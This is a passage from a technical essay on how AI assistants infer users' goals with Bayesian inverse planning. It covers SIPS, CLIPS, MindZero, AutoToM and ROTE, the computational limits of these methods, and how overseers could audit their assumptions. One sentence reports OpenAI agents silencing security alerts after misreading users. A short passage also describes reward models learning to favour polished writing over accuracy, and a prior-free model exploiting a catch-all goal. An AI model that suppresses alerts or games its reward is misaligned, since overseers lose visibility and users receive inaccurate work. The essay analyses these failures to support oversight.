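In the worst case, the program infers the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot inferring people's preferences from how they crossed a grid that contained lava. In one example, a person had only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model wrongly included several shorter and safer routes among the person's options, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long walks.

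The harm from these errors varied greatly. When the robot's model included a best option that the person didn't have and omitted some that they did, the robot lost an average of 2.06 points. When the model included extra options but omitted none, the average loss was 0.23. A few very large losses accounted for much of the higher average. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that developers err towards including too many options.

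A program may also wrongly assume that the record includes everything the user knew. A doctor's decision may look poor, for example, because nobody recorded what the doctor saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the smallest change to the record that would make the person's actions look optimal. An overseer could use this idea to look for something the user might have known, such as the contents of a colleague's email, that would explain a puzzling session.

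*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that much earlier work on modelling human error assumes people's behaviour stays fixed over time. But people make different mistakes in their first week with a program than in their tenth. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that behaviour only partly reveals how an agent thinks the world works, so predictions about new situations remain uncertain even when a model fits past behaviour well.

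### Noticing that no listed goal fits

An error in the model is easiest to detect when the user takes an action to which the program assigns zero probability. If the user compresses a file and the program includes only deleting, moving and copying, the model is incomplete. Freedman and colleagues say that the robot should then fall back on a safe standard behaviour. However, the Boltzmann formula gives every listed action some probability, so this check can't detect a strange combination of familiar actions.

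A more sensitive method is to add a hypothesis called "something else", which gives each of the three actions a probability of one third. Suppose this hypothesis starts at 0.10, with "back up" and "free space" at 0.45 each. The last row of the table uses the earlier session of seven copies and three deletions, in which the user may have been archiving files.

| Behaviour | "Back up" | "Free space" | "Something else" |
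|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Two copies | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Seven copies and three deletions | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

In the last case, the original program gave "back up" a probability of 0.94. The new one gives 0.94 to "something else", so the assistant can stop and ask. The new program can detect the problem while the user is still busy, whereas an overseer usually runs a posterior predictive check afterwards. It doesn't identify the missing goal, and it can raise a false alarm when a user is merely erratic, but asking a question is reasonable in either case.

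This method still fails for the user who shares files, because sharing and backing up look the same, and each further copy makes "something else" less probable. But the method does make the assistant's question safer. If the user copies one file and then says they don't want a backup, the probability of "free space" rises to only 0.55 instead of 1, and "something else" gets the remaining 0.45. The assistant then has a reason to follow up with an open question, such as "What are these copies for?", before it deletes anything.

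### Is the error easier to find in a program?

Learned assistants misread users too, as OpenAI's agents did when they silenced security alerts. Such assistants don't need a fixed list of goals, but their training often depends on a simple model of people. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, then train a reward model on the assumption that people choose by something like the Boltzmann formula. If people overlook mistakes in well-written answers, the reward model may learn to score good writing above accuracy, much as the robot inferred that the shopper liked flashy packaging.

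A mistake in a learned reward function is hard to locate because it is spread across a network. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls this opacity a key limitation of training with such functions. In a probabilistic program, an overseer can compare the list of actions with what the user's software allowed, so an error in that list should be easier to find.

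The advantage is smaller for missing goals, because no line of the program is wrong and its short list of goals makes this error more likely. But the overseer can still use the list to find where the program will fail. For each action, they can write down every reason someone might have for it, and the program will misread any reason that isn't on the list. With a learned assistant, they would have to test each reason separately to find out which ones it misunderstands.

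## Can inference keep up with the range of things users want?

A developer who notices a missing goal can add it to the list. Adding "share" to the file-copying program requires only one more set of costs, and scoring it takes almost no time. But people often want several things at once, and an assistant that has to consider every combination soon runs out of time.

Suppose a user wants to either leave each file in a folder alone, back it up, send it to someone or delete it. With four options per file, two files allow 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and n files allow 4ⁿ. The last column shows how long scoring every combination would take at a thousandth of a second each.

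| Files | Possible goals | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.02 seconds |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 10 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

The assistant would have to update these scores after every action.

### What makes inference slow

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, give a simple formula for the cost of exact inverse planning:

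cost ∝ number of goals × planning budget × number of actions observed

The planning budget is the number of search steps the program uses to predict a single action. With 800 goals, a budget of 100 search steps and ten observed actions, the program needs 800,000 search steps. Doubling any one of these quantities only doubles the total, but the number of goals can grow exponentially with something else, such as the number of files.

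Cutting the planning budget saves time but makes the predictions worse. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried budgets between 5 and 500, predictions made with larger budgets matched people's guesses about goals more closely.

Reasoning about what others think requires further computation, which the formula leaves out. A user who knows that the assistant is watching may act partly to inform it. To interpret such an action, the assistant has to model what the user thinks the assistant believes, and that model contains a simulated assistant with its own guesses about the user. With ten possible goals at each level of nesting, a straightforward program scores 10 plans at the first level, 100 at the second and 1,000 at the third.

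CLIPS avoids this with its joint plan, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopted partly because the full game between a user and an assistant is intractable in general. This shortcut also means the program can't represent some users, such as someone who adds detail because they expect the assistant to misunderstand.

### Why approximation is not a general cure

Bayesian inference is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Defenders of Bayesian models often reply that minds and machines only need to approximate the right answer, for example by sampling some of the hypotheses.

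Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) reject this reply in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, citing proofs that the intractable computations in existing Bayesian models are also intractable to approximate.

The folder of ten files shows why sampling can fail. If an assistant draws 1,000 of the million or so combinations at random, it has about a one in a thousand chance of including the right one. Sequential Monte Carlo can do much better when the user's early actions help indicate the goal, because the assistant can then concentrate on hypotheses that have fitted so far. But early actions may be uninformative or misleading. The proofs imply that no method can be both fast and reasonably accurate on every problem unless, contrary to common belief, NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

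These proofs cover unrestricted problems, so inference may still work in the situations an assistant meets. But they do show that proposing to approximate isn't enough, and that a developer also has to explain what makes users' goals easier to infer than the worst case.

### Restrictions that make it tractable

*The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) describes two restrictions that together make exact inference fast. Each unknown must have only a few possible values, and the network must have low "treewidth", which roughly means that the program never has to process many unknowns together.

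In the folder of ten files, each file is an unknown with four possible values. How much work the program has to do depends on how the files are connected:

- **Separate files.** If what the user wants for one file has no bearing on the others, and each action concerns a single file, the program can treat every file as its own small problem. It needs 10 × 4 = 40 scores.
- **A chain.** If each file's fate depends only on the file before it, the program compares neighbouring pairs, which takes 9 × 16 = 144 scores.
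- **Everything connected.** If any file's fate may depend on all the others, the program may need all 1,048,576.

Kwisthout notes that researchers know less about which restrictions make approximate inference fast. Restricting the network also doesn't remove the computation needed for planning, since the program still has to work out how someone with each goal would act.

In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013) study inverse planning itself, which is NP-hard in general even though people infer goals quickly. They use fixed-parameter tractability, the study of problems that become easy to solve when one particular feature is small. In the file example, inference time grows explosively with the number of files but only in proportion to the number of actions. Three files allow only 64 goals, so the assistant could follow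 a very long session.

Each restriction is also an assumption about the user, so an overseer should include it in the first check. For example, a developer might make a program fast enough to use by having it treat files separately. The program then cannot represent a user who has two copies of a report and wants to delete either one but keep the other. It may calculate that each copy is probably unwanted and delete both.

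### How far SIPS and CLIPS have got

The original tests of SIPS used between 3 and 20 goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the program ten hypotheses for each goal, so the computation grew with the number of goals. They called the restriction to finite sets of goals an important limitation and suggested describing goals with a grammar, which can generate unlimited combinations from a few rules.

SIPS has since become much faster. The 2020 version took 0.86 seconds per action in the maze. In the 2024 research statement, Zhi-Xuan reports 13 milliseconds for a maze of the same kind, and an overall speed of 10 to 75 actions per second on one processor. People rarely act that fast, so the claim that SIPS runs faster than real time is credible for tasks of this size.

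CLIPS has not had a comparable test with a long list of goals. In its maze experiments, where the possible goals were four gems, it evaluated 528 combinations of goal, costs and β. With 800 goals, the same approach would need 105,600 combinations, each with its own plan to update. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that CLIPS could use sequential Monte Carlo when there are too many hypotheses, but they evaluated every combination in their experiments because it was feasible and avoided random variation in the results.

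The web-browsing assistant that Zhi-Xuan plans to build on CLIPS would be a much harder test, because users can do so many different tasks in a browser. It does not appear to have been released yet. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (October 2025) still described web agents as a future application, and Zhi-Xuan's homepage listed no release at the end of 2025. The project isn't late, since Zhi-Xuan joined NUS in August 2025 and the grant proposal schedules the browser extension for the second year.

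### Proposing goals instead of listing them

When people watch someone act, they think of a few plausible goals rather than every possible one, and drop those that stop making sense. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* turns this into an algorithm called open-ended SIPS and tests it on a version of Block Words, a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Earlier versions gave the observer a list of 5 to 20 possible words, but here the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which allowed between 145 and 807 words per game.

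After each action, the program goes through these steps:

1. It looks at the letters the person has just stacked and proposes a few words that would complete them, using statistics about which letters follow which in English. This takes about the same time however long the dictionary is.
2. It goes back over the person's earlier actions and calculates how probable they would be for someone spelling each proposed word.
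3. It gives each new word a weight, using the formula below.
4. It updates the weights of the words it was already considering, then draws a fixed number of hypotheses from the old and new words together. Words with more weight are more likely to survive.

weight = P(word) × P(actions | word) / P(proposing the word)

The division stops a word from gaining probability just because it is proposed often. If the letter statistics make "pink" five times as common as "think" among the proposals, each "pink" counts for a fifth as much.

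Suppose the person has stacked blocks to spell "ink", so "pink" is a natural guess. Then they put a T on top of the P. A program that only completes letters would still suggest "pink", but open-ended SIPS gives it a very low weight, because someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover the P they needed next.

With two hypotheses and ten actions, the program has to predict at most about 130 actions, compared with 8,000 for exact inference over 800 words. NUS Computing reports that SIPS ran 12 to 85 times faster than exact methods, and Zhi-Xuan's research statement lists times as low as 0.08 seconds per action for the open-ended version. The claim in Zhi-Xuan's thesis that SIPS scales to hundreds of goals fits these results, but all the goals were words spelled from the same few blocks.

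Open-ended SIPS was about as accurate as exact inference, but neither gave the true word a high probability. With ten hypotheses, open-ended SIPS gave it an average probability of 0.18 over a game. Hundreds of words can fit the first few blocks, so an assistant would often have to wait or ask even if its inference were perfect.

A hundred people also played the game as observers. Their guesses were closer to those of open-ended SIPS than to those of exact inference, and matched most closely when the program kept only two hypotheses. With two, the program also made some of the same mistakes as people. In one game, the early moves suggested "atom" or "custom", and both people and the program kept favoring these words for too long. A developer who wants an accurate assistant should therefore use more hypotheses than the number that best imitates people.

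All four checks still work in this design. An overseer can still read the dictionary, the prior, β and the planning budget, and the proposals affect only which words the program considers. But the overseer also needs a record of the proposals, because a word that was never proposed will have a probability of zero in the log even if the program would have rated it highly. If the dictionary has only a few hundred words, the overseer can rerun the session with all of them to see what the assistant missed.

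The method works well in Block Words because a half-finished word gives strong clues about the rest, and a dictionary contains nearly every possible goal. Computer work often lacks both advantages. Many tasks begin with opening a browser or searching an inbox, which reveals little, and no list covers everything a user might want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues plan to use language models for statistics on which subgoals tend to go together.

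### A network that replaces the inference

MindZero, the small language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to list possible goals, does without the explicit calculation once training is over. If q is the probability it gives to a goal, its reward during training is:

reward = sum of q × log(P(actions | goal) × P(goal)) − sum of q × log(q)

Both sums run over the goals that the model lists. The first rewards goals that are plausible and explain the person's actions. The second rewards spreading the probability over several goals. The file-copying program shows how they work together. After one copy, P(actions | goal) × P(goal) is 0.36 for "back up" and 0.045 for "free space", so three possible answers would earn these rewards:

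| Probability of "back up" | Probability of "free space" | Full reward | Reward without the second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.90 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.37 | −2.06 |

The full reward is highest when the answer equals the posterior from Bayes' rule. Without the second sum, the reward is highest when the answer expresses complete certainty. Training on the full reward therefore teaches the model to approximate Bayesian inference without labels for what people really wanted.

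Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero in a simulated household where an assistant fetches objects for someone who is, for example, setting a table or loading a dishwasher. The model must describe each goal by choosing from five types of task, eleven kinds of object and five places to put them, and a goal can include several of each object. Even with a limit of three of each, this format allows about 105 million goals, most of which make little sense. MindZero lists ten goals, whereas scoring all 105 million would take 29 hours at a thousandth of a second each.

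The table shows how much the assistant sped up the task when different models inferred the goal. A speedup of 19.1 per cent means that a 100-step task takes 84 steps.

| Model inferring the goal | Speedup for simulated people | Speedup for 12 real people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |
| MindZero, trained from Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 19.7% |

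A small model barely helped before training but rivalled much larger models afterwards. The speedup for simulated people depended on several parts of the method. It fell to 10.3 per cent when the model named only one goal, to 5.2 per cent without the second sum in the reward, and to 17.0 per cent without the prior. Leaving out the prior also opened a loophole, because a goal that includes every object in the apartment fits whatever the person picks up.

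The study with real people goes further than the CLIPS experiments because participants received help instead of only watching, although the researchers still chose their goals. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant, but with only 12 students and four tasks, even a sizeable difference could have failed to reach significance. The large models also ran without extended reasoning, because the assistant had to respond in real time, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

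In a separate gridworld test, where the person wants to put two particular blocks together, MindZero achieved speedups of 23.0 and 24.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash achieved none, because their inferences about the goal kept changing and so the assistant kept changing direction. This comparison is less fair than the household one, since only MindZero's instructions included the fact that the person always picks up the nearer block first.

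Zhang and colleagues left the existing model-based methods, ThoughtTracing and AutoToM, out of the assistance tests because both were too slow. Both call a language model many times to propose and score hypotheses. SIPS handles an action in milliseconds when someone has written a suitable planner, but the tests don't show how it would have compared.

One test, with questions about a person's goals and beliefs in a household, did include the slower methods. When both used the same small model, Qwen3-4B, MindZero answered 72.7 per cent correctly and AutoToM 54.7 per cent, and MindZero needed about a fourteenth of the computation. But when speed didn't matter, AutoToM's explicit inference was slightly more accurate with a strong language model. It reached 80.2 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 77.8 per cent for the best version of MindZero.

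### Which checks survive

An overseer can still read MindZero's conclusions, because the model writes the possible goals and their probabilities in a fixed format. A separate planner chooses the actions, so the overseer can also check whether the assistant acts on those conclusions. In the gridworld, the planner scores each action by its average value across the listed goals, weighted by their probabilities. It then picks an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, so the overseer has to compare a series of choices with the predicted frequencies instead of recalculating a single choice.

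The other two checks fail. The fixed format shows which goals the model can express, but the model's assumptions about how people pursue those goals are in the network's weights. In the gridworld, an overseer could at least read the planner that supplied P(actions | goal) during training, although the network may not always match it. In the household, a large language model supplied both that probability and the prior, so there was no readable account of human behaviour even in training. The overseer can find out why the model ranks one goal above another only by changing the input and comparing the outputs.

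Developers can use a network for speed without giving up these checks. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017) proposes training networks to guess the choices a person probably made while planning, while an explicit program still models how people act and calculates how well each guess explains the evidence. Poor guesses make inference slower or less accurate, but they don't change the assumptions an overseer reads.

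The same division of labour could work for MindZero. The hard part is finding ten good candidates among 105 million. Scoring those ten with a written program would take about a hundredth of a second at the speed assumed earlier. The assistant could then use the program's probabilities instead of the network's, and the overseer could trace each probability back to its terms. Any goal the network failed to propose would still be missing, so the assistant would also need a hypothesis such as "something else" to detect when none of the ten fits.

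This arrangement requires a program that predicts what people do in the task at hand. One exists for the household simulator, because CLIPS also ran there, but nobody has written one for most of what people do on a computer.

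## Can language models write the programs, and do the results stay auditable?

CLIPS works in a maze and a simulated household because researchers wrote code describing both. An assistant on someone's computer would need hundreds of such descriptions, and language models could write them. These models already contain information about why people copy files into shared folders, which the ten-line program lacked. But some of the ways a language model can contribute to a program leave an overseer much more to read than others.

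### AutoToM

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, present a system that builds a new model of a person for every question. It reads a story or a record of someone's behaviour, along with a question about what that person wants, believes or will do. It then assembles a small Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Lumière used:

1. A language model extracts what an observer could see, such as the person's actions and the state of the world.
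2. It proposes which hidden variables matter at the latest moment. The options are the person's goal, what they have observed, what they believe, and what they think is in someone else's mind.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable. The system discards those that the language model rates as very unlikely.
4. The language model estimates each probability in the network, such as how likely someone with a given belief and goal is to act as this person did. Ordinary arithmetic combines these estimates into a posterior.
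5. The system tries adding each missing variable, keeps the one that most improves a score, and repeats this until nothing helps. If the score is still below a threshold, it includes an earlier moment of the story and goes through the process again.

With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM answered 82.4 per cent of questions correctly, averaged over five benchmarks. GPT-4o alone scored 63.4 per cent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best reasoning model in the comparison, scored 74.2 per cent. Two earlier systems that combined inverse planning with language models scored below 50 per cent because their designers had fixed the variables in advance to suit a few kinds of question.

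Much of AutoToM's lead over Gemini comes from MMToM-QA, a benchmark with very long texts, where AutoToM scored 83 per cent and Gemini 54. On the other four benchmarks, AutoToM led by an average of three points. These rivals date from early 2025, and Wizwand's benchmark-tracking page *theory of mind reasoning* lists a newer method, UserHarness, at 98.5 per cent on MMToM-QA. AutoToM was also weaker on questions about goals, which matter most to an assistant. It answered 69 per cent of these correctly on MMToM-QA, compared with 97 per cent of questions about beliefs.

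Zhang and colleagues also ran AutoToM on the food-truck scenarios from Baker and colleagues. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs, compared with 0.91 and 0.78 for the program that Baker and colleagues wrote by hand. AutoToM came close without anyone writing a program for the task, though the comparison is rough because AutoToM read captions of the scenes.

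In a simulated household, an assistant sped up another agent's tasks by 27.7 per cent when it used AutoToM to infer the agent's goal. The speedup was only 6.8 per cent when GPT-4o inferred the goal, hardly more than the 6.3 per cent from guessing goals at random. However, AutoToM was too slow for MindZero's assistance tests.

### A rule that rewards confidence

AutoToM decides which variables to include with this score:

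score = −entropy − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 0.693 when two answers are equally probable. A model therefore scores best when it gives a confident answer with few variables.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a florist, Kavya, who has seen fresh roses in her shop and wants to make a bouquet. A monkey sneaks in and damages the roses without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's initial model includes only what she observed and what she believes, and it gives "fresh" a probability of 0.50. The entropy is 0.693 and the two hidden variables add a penalty of 0.04, so the score is −0.733, which is below the threshold of −0.693.

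AutoToM then adds Kavya's goal and takes her action into account. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she believes are damaged. If this raises the probability of "fresh" to, say, 0.90, the entropy falls to 0.325. The penalty for three hidden variables is 0.06, so the new score is −0.385 and the model passes.

In this case the extra variable leads to the right answer. But the score would also be −0.385 if the model had given a probability of 0.90 to "damaged", because the formula measures only how certain the answer is, not how well the model describes Kavya. AutoToM accepts a new hidden variable only if the score rises, so it rejects any variable that makes the answer less certain, even if the doubt is justified.

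The invented Lumière numbers show how this could mislead an assistant that has to estimate whether a user who has paused would welcome help.

| Model | Probability that the user would welcome help | Score | Predicted share of moments with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without distraction | 0.67 | −0.66 | 24% |
| With distraction | 0.45 | −0.73 | 35% |

The rule ranks the model without distraction above the more realistic model, and only the model without distraction passes the threshold. AutoToM's variables don't include distraction, but they do include beliefs, which can create doubt in the same way. For example, a user who deletes a file may want to free space, or may wrongly believe that the file has a backup.

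A better rule may be to compare models by how probable each makes the observed data, as statisticians commonly do. If users pause in about 35 per cent of moments, the last column of the table shows that only the model with distraction fits them. The probability of the data is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so a system that computes a posterior already has an estimate of it.

AutoToM's rule works well on benchmarks because the story determines a single answer to nearly every question, so uncertainty usually means that the model has left something out. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the system from adding variables, its accuracy fell from 82.4 to 77.5 per cent, and when they let it consider only the last moment of each story, accuracy fell to 69.1 per cent. Real users' actions often leave their intent unclear. If a user has copied one file and the possible intents are equally likely, the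 right response may be to ask a question, but a system that keeps adjusting its model until one intent becomes more likely will not ask.

### Numbers that come from a language model

An overseer can easily read the structure of an AutoToM model, which lists the hidden variables, their possible values and the probability of each answer. The overseer can also see how much each observation changed the result, as in the log from the file-copying program.

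In the file-copying program, each change in the odds follows from the costs and β. In AutoToM, however, it comes straight from a language model, so the overseer has nothing further to look up. This problem affects every term in AutoToM but only one in CLIPS's formula, the probability of the user's words.

Other systems also rely on language models for these numbers. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues) presents ThoughtTracing, which generates hypotheses about a person's mind and weights them by the evidence, as in sequential Monte Carlo. Two systems from 2026 also get these numbers from language models. REVOIR is one, and MindZero does so during its household training.

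Taking the likelihood from a language model can introduce two faults that an overseer should test for. Renaming a goal has no effect on the file-copying program, but a language model estimates probabilities from the words themselves, so renaming or rephrasing the goal can change the answer. The estimates may also contradict each other. The Boltzmann formula guarantees that the probabilities of deleting, moving and copying add up to one, but a language model that scores one action at a time might rate all three as 80 per cent likely. An overseer can check for the first fault by rewording the question and for the second by asking about every available action.

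An opaque number can still be a good one. In the tests of Centaur, for example, Llama came close to specialists' models. And the penalty of 5 for a deletion in the file-copying program was only a programmer's guess. But that guess stays fixed, so an overseer can compare it with real behaviour once, correct it, and rely on the correction in later sessions. AutoToM makes new estimates for each case, and they depend on which language model makes them. In MindZero's comparison, AutoToM was far more accurate with Gemini-3-Flash than with a small model using the same method.

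### Writing the numbers into the program

A language model can instead write its numbers into the code, before any inference takes place. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a system that does this for short stories about sport. A typical story reports who won several canoe races, then asks how strong one of the athletes is and who will win the next race. The system works in stages:

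1. A language model translates each fact and question into a line of code. These lines refer to functions that don't exist yet, such as one for an athlete's strength.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which things depend on which.
3. It writes a program in WebPPL that defines all the missing functions, including their probabilities.
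4. WebPPL runs the program many times and keeps the runs that match the facts, which is the crude method from the file-copying example.

This approach could help with the missing goal in that example. Suppose a user copies a report into a shared folder just before a meeting. A language model that has learned what shared folders are for might write a program with the priors and likelihoods below, which are invented. The last column shows the result if an overseer thinks most of these users make backups and changes the priors to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

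| Goal | Prior | P(copy to shared folder given goal) | Posterior | Posterior with the overseer's priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| share | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| back up | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| free space | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The overseer still can't find out why the language model wrote 0.6. But the number is in the code, so the overseer can check it the same way as a number a person typed and can predict the effect of changing it.

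Wong and colleagues compared their programs with people's judgments in three experiments. In one, the stories explained how strength and effort affect the result. In another, the stories left this out, so people and programs had to supply it. The third added remarks that other participants had made up, such as ones about injuries or performance-enhancing drugs, so the programs had to handle factors the researchers hadn't planned for. Across the experiments, the programs generally agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. They also matched people better than the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, did when it answered directly or reasoned step by step in words.

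These results concern athletes, not users' goals, and they measure agreement with onlookers. The task was also easier than it sounds, because the language model was given example programs for the other two sports before writing one about canoe racing, and in all three sports one fixed trait and one changing factor determine performance. A request to an assistant may not resemble any example.

The weakest point for an overseer is how the system accepts a program. A language model scores several candidates for the early stages, but in the last stage the system accepts the first program that runs and returns an answer. This excludes programs that crash, but not programs that run with a reversed sign or an unreasonable prior.

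Reading the English description instead of the code isn't safe either, because the two can differ. Wong and colleagues added the list of dependencies because they found it made the programs match the description more accurately. An easy safeguard would be to have the language model write several programs for the same request. Wong and colleagues generated ten for each story, to represent ten different people. An assistant could instead compare the conclusions of its ten programs and ask the user for clarification when they differ. Agreement would be less informative, since all ten could contain the same mistake.

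### Scripts without goals

People often act out of routine, and an observer can predict the next step of a routine without knowing its purpose. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a system called ROTE on this idea. A language model watches someone's first few actions and writes many short Python scripts that might have produced them. Each script names exactly one action for every situation. ROTE then scores the scripts with a simple formula, in which n is the number of available actions and ε is the assumed rate of departures from the script:

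P(action | script) = 1 − ε if the script names that action, and ε / (n − 1) if it doesn't

Jha and colleagues' gridworld has six actions. If ε is 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a script's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. A single mistake therefore lowers a script's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a script that makes none.

In the file example, one script might be "copy every file to another drive, then delete the originals", which could describe the earlier user with seven copies and three deletions.

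In ROTE, the opaque language model chooses which scripts are considered but does not compute their likelihoods, so an overseer can recalculate each script's score from the code and ε. Scripts gain or lose weight according to how well they predict what the person does, a test that AutoToM's selection rule lacks.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on people by asking ten participants to act out ten routines in the gridworld and 25 others to predict their next actions. ROTE predicted these actions about as accurately as the human observers and more accurately than AutoToM. It beat the observers on some repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. The observers did much better when the person had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

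The experiment favoured ROTE because the participants had been told which routine to act out. AutoToM also ran on open models with at most 16 billion parameters, whereas its original tests used GPT-4o.

ROTE predicts actions and doesn't infer goals, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that knows the archiving script can copy the next file for the user. But if the other drive fills up, the assistant can't tell from the script whether the user would rather compress the files, buy more storage or stop. The script resembles a planner that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which only lists what a person does and is therefore compatible with any goal.

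The designs differ most in where their numbers come from and how they choose between programs. The table includes LIRAS, by Ying and colleagues, because its language model describes only the situation, and a planner computes the likelihood.

| Design | What the language model supplies | Where the likelihood comes from | How the system chooses a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | variables, hypotheses and probabilities | a language model, during inference | confidence, minus a charge for complexity |
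| Wong and colleagues | the whole program | numbers in the code | the first one that runs |
| ROTE | scripts | match or mismatch, with one error rate | fit to past actions |
| LIRAS | code for the rules and the scene | a planner | one program per task |

### Reviewing programs that did not exist yesterday

Even a readable program is little use to an overseer who has no time to read it. Developers can have CLIPS's program reviewed before anyone uses it, but if an assistant writes a new program for each request, a thousand users who each make 20 requests a day will generate 20,000 programs daily. At five minutes per program, reading them all would take more than 200 people working full time, and most of the assistants would have acted long before a reviewer reached their program.

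One reply is to automate the review. Software can run each new program forwards to look for implausible simulated users, and can test the inference with simulation-based calibration, although these checks would delay the assistant. Judging whether a prior of 0.6 for "share" is sensible requires knowledge of people, so the reviewer would probably have to be another language model. That reviewer might well overlook the errors that the model writing the program is most likely to make, since LeGris and colleagues found that language models tend to struggle with the same ARC puzzles.

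Developers could also restrict the language model to a library of parts that people have already reviewed. AutoToM comes close to this, because at any moment in a story it can choose among only 30 combinations of variables, all of which an overseer could study in advance. But a library can be too small. When Zhang and colleagues used one standard structure for every question, AutoToM's average score fell from 82.4 to 72.6 per cent, and its score on a benchmark about several people interacting fell from 81.4 to 50.8 per cent.

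Jha and colleagues found a similar limit when they had the language model write its scripts in a strict format, as a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. The strict format did no harm with simulated agents that followed simple routines. But a looser format worked better for human players, and in a complex household simulator the strict format did significantly worse than free code. Reusing scripts looks more promising. ROTE's scripts from one gridworld still predicted the same agent in a new one, less accurately than before but better than the alternatives, so a script that someone has reviewed could be used in more than one environment.

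A library of structures doesn't specify their contents, though. AutoToM's 30 combinations include a slot for the goal, and a language model fills it each time. If the library also fixed the possible goals, an overseer could review them in advance, but users would again have goals that weren't on the list.

The remaining reply is to log every program and examine the important ones afterwards. Zhang and colleagues built a debugging tool that shows how this might work. In their example, a chef named Kofi adds peanut butter to a soup, and an apprentice replaces it with tomato paste. AutoToM inferred that Kofi believed the soup contained tomato paste, and its explanation was that he had observed it. The user objected that the story doesn't say whether Kofi saw the tomato paste, and that the stated goal should mention peanut butter. AutoToM recalculated and gave the right answer.

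This is a single demonstration, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often people find such errors. Anyone who had read the story could check this one, because it was in a statement about what Kofi saw. A poor estimate of how likely Kofi was to keep cooking would have been much harder to spot.

The log has to contain the language model's outputs as well as the questions it was asked. Developers retire models, as OpenAI retired the one CLIPS used, and an overseer who has only the questions may then be unable to reproduce the numbers.

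Logs can help explain a mistake, but they can't stop an assistant from deleting a file. Developers could therefore let the assistant act alone when it uses a program that someone has reviewed and tested against real behaviour. When the assistant has just written the program, it could show the user the inferred goal and wait for approval before doing anything that is hard to undo. Users would face more questions about unusual requests, for which a new program is also most likely to infer the wrong goal.
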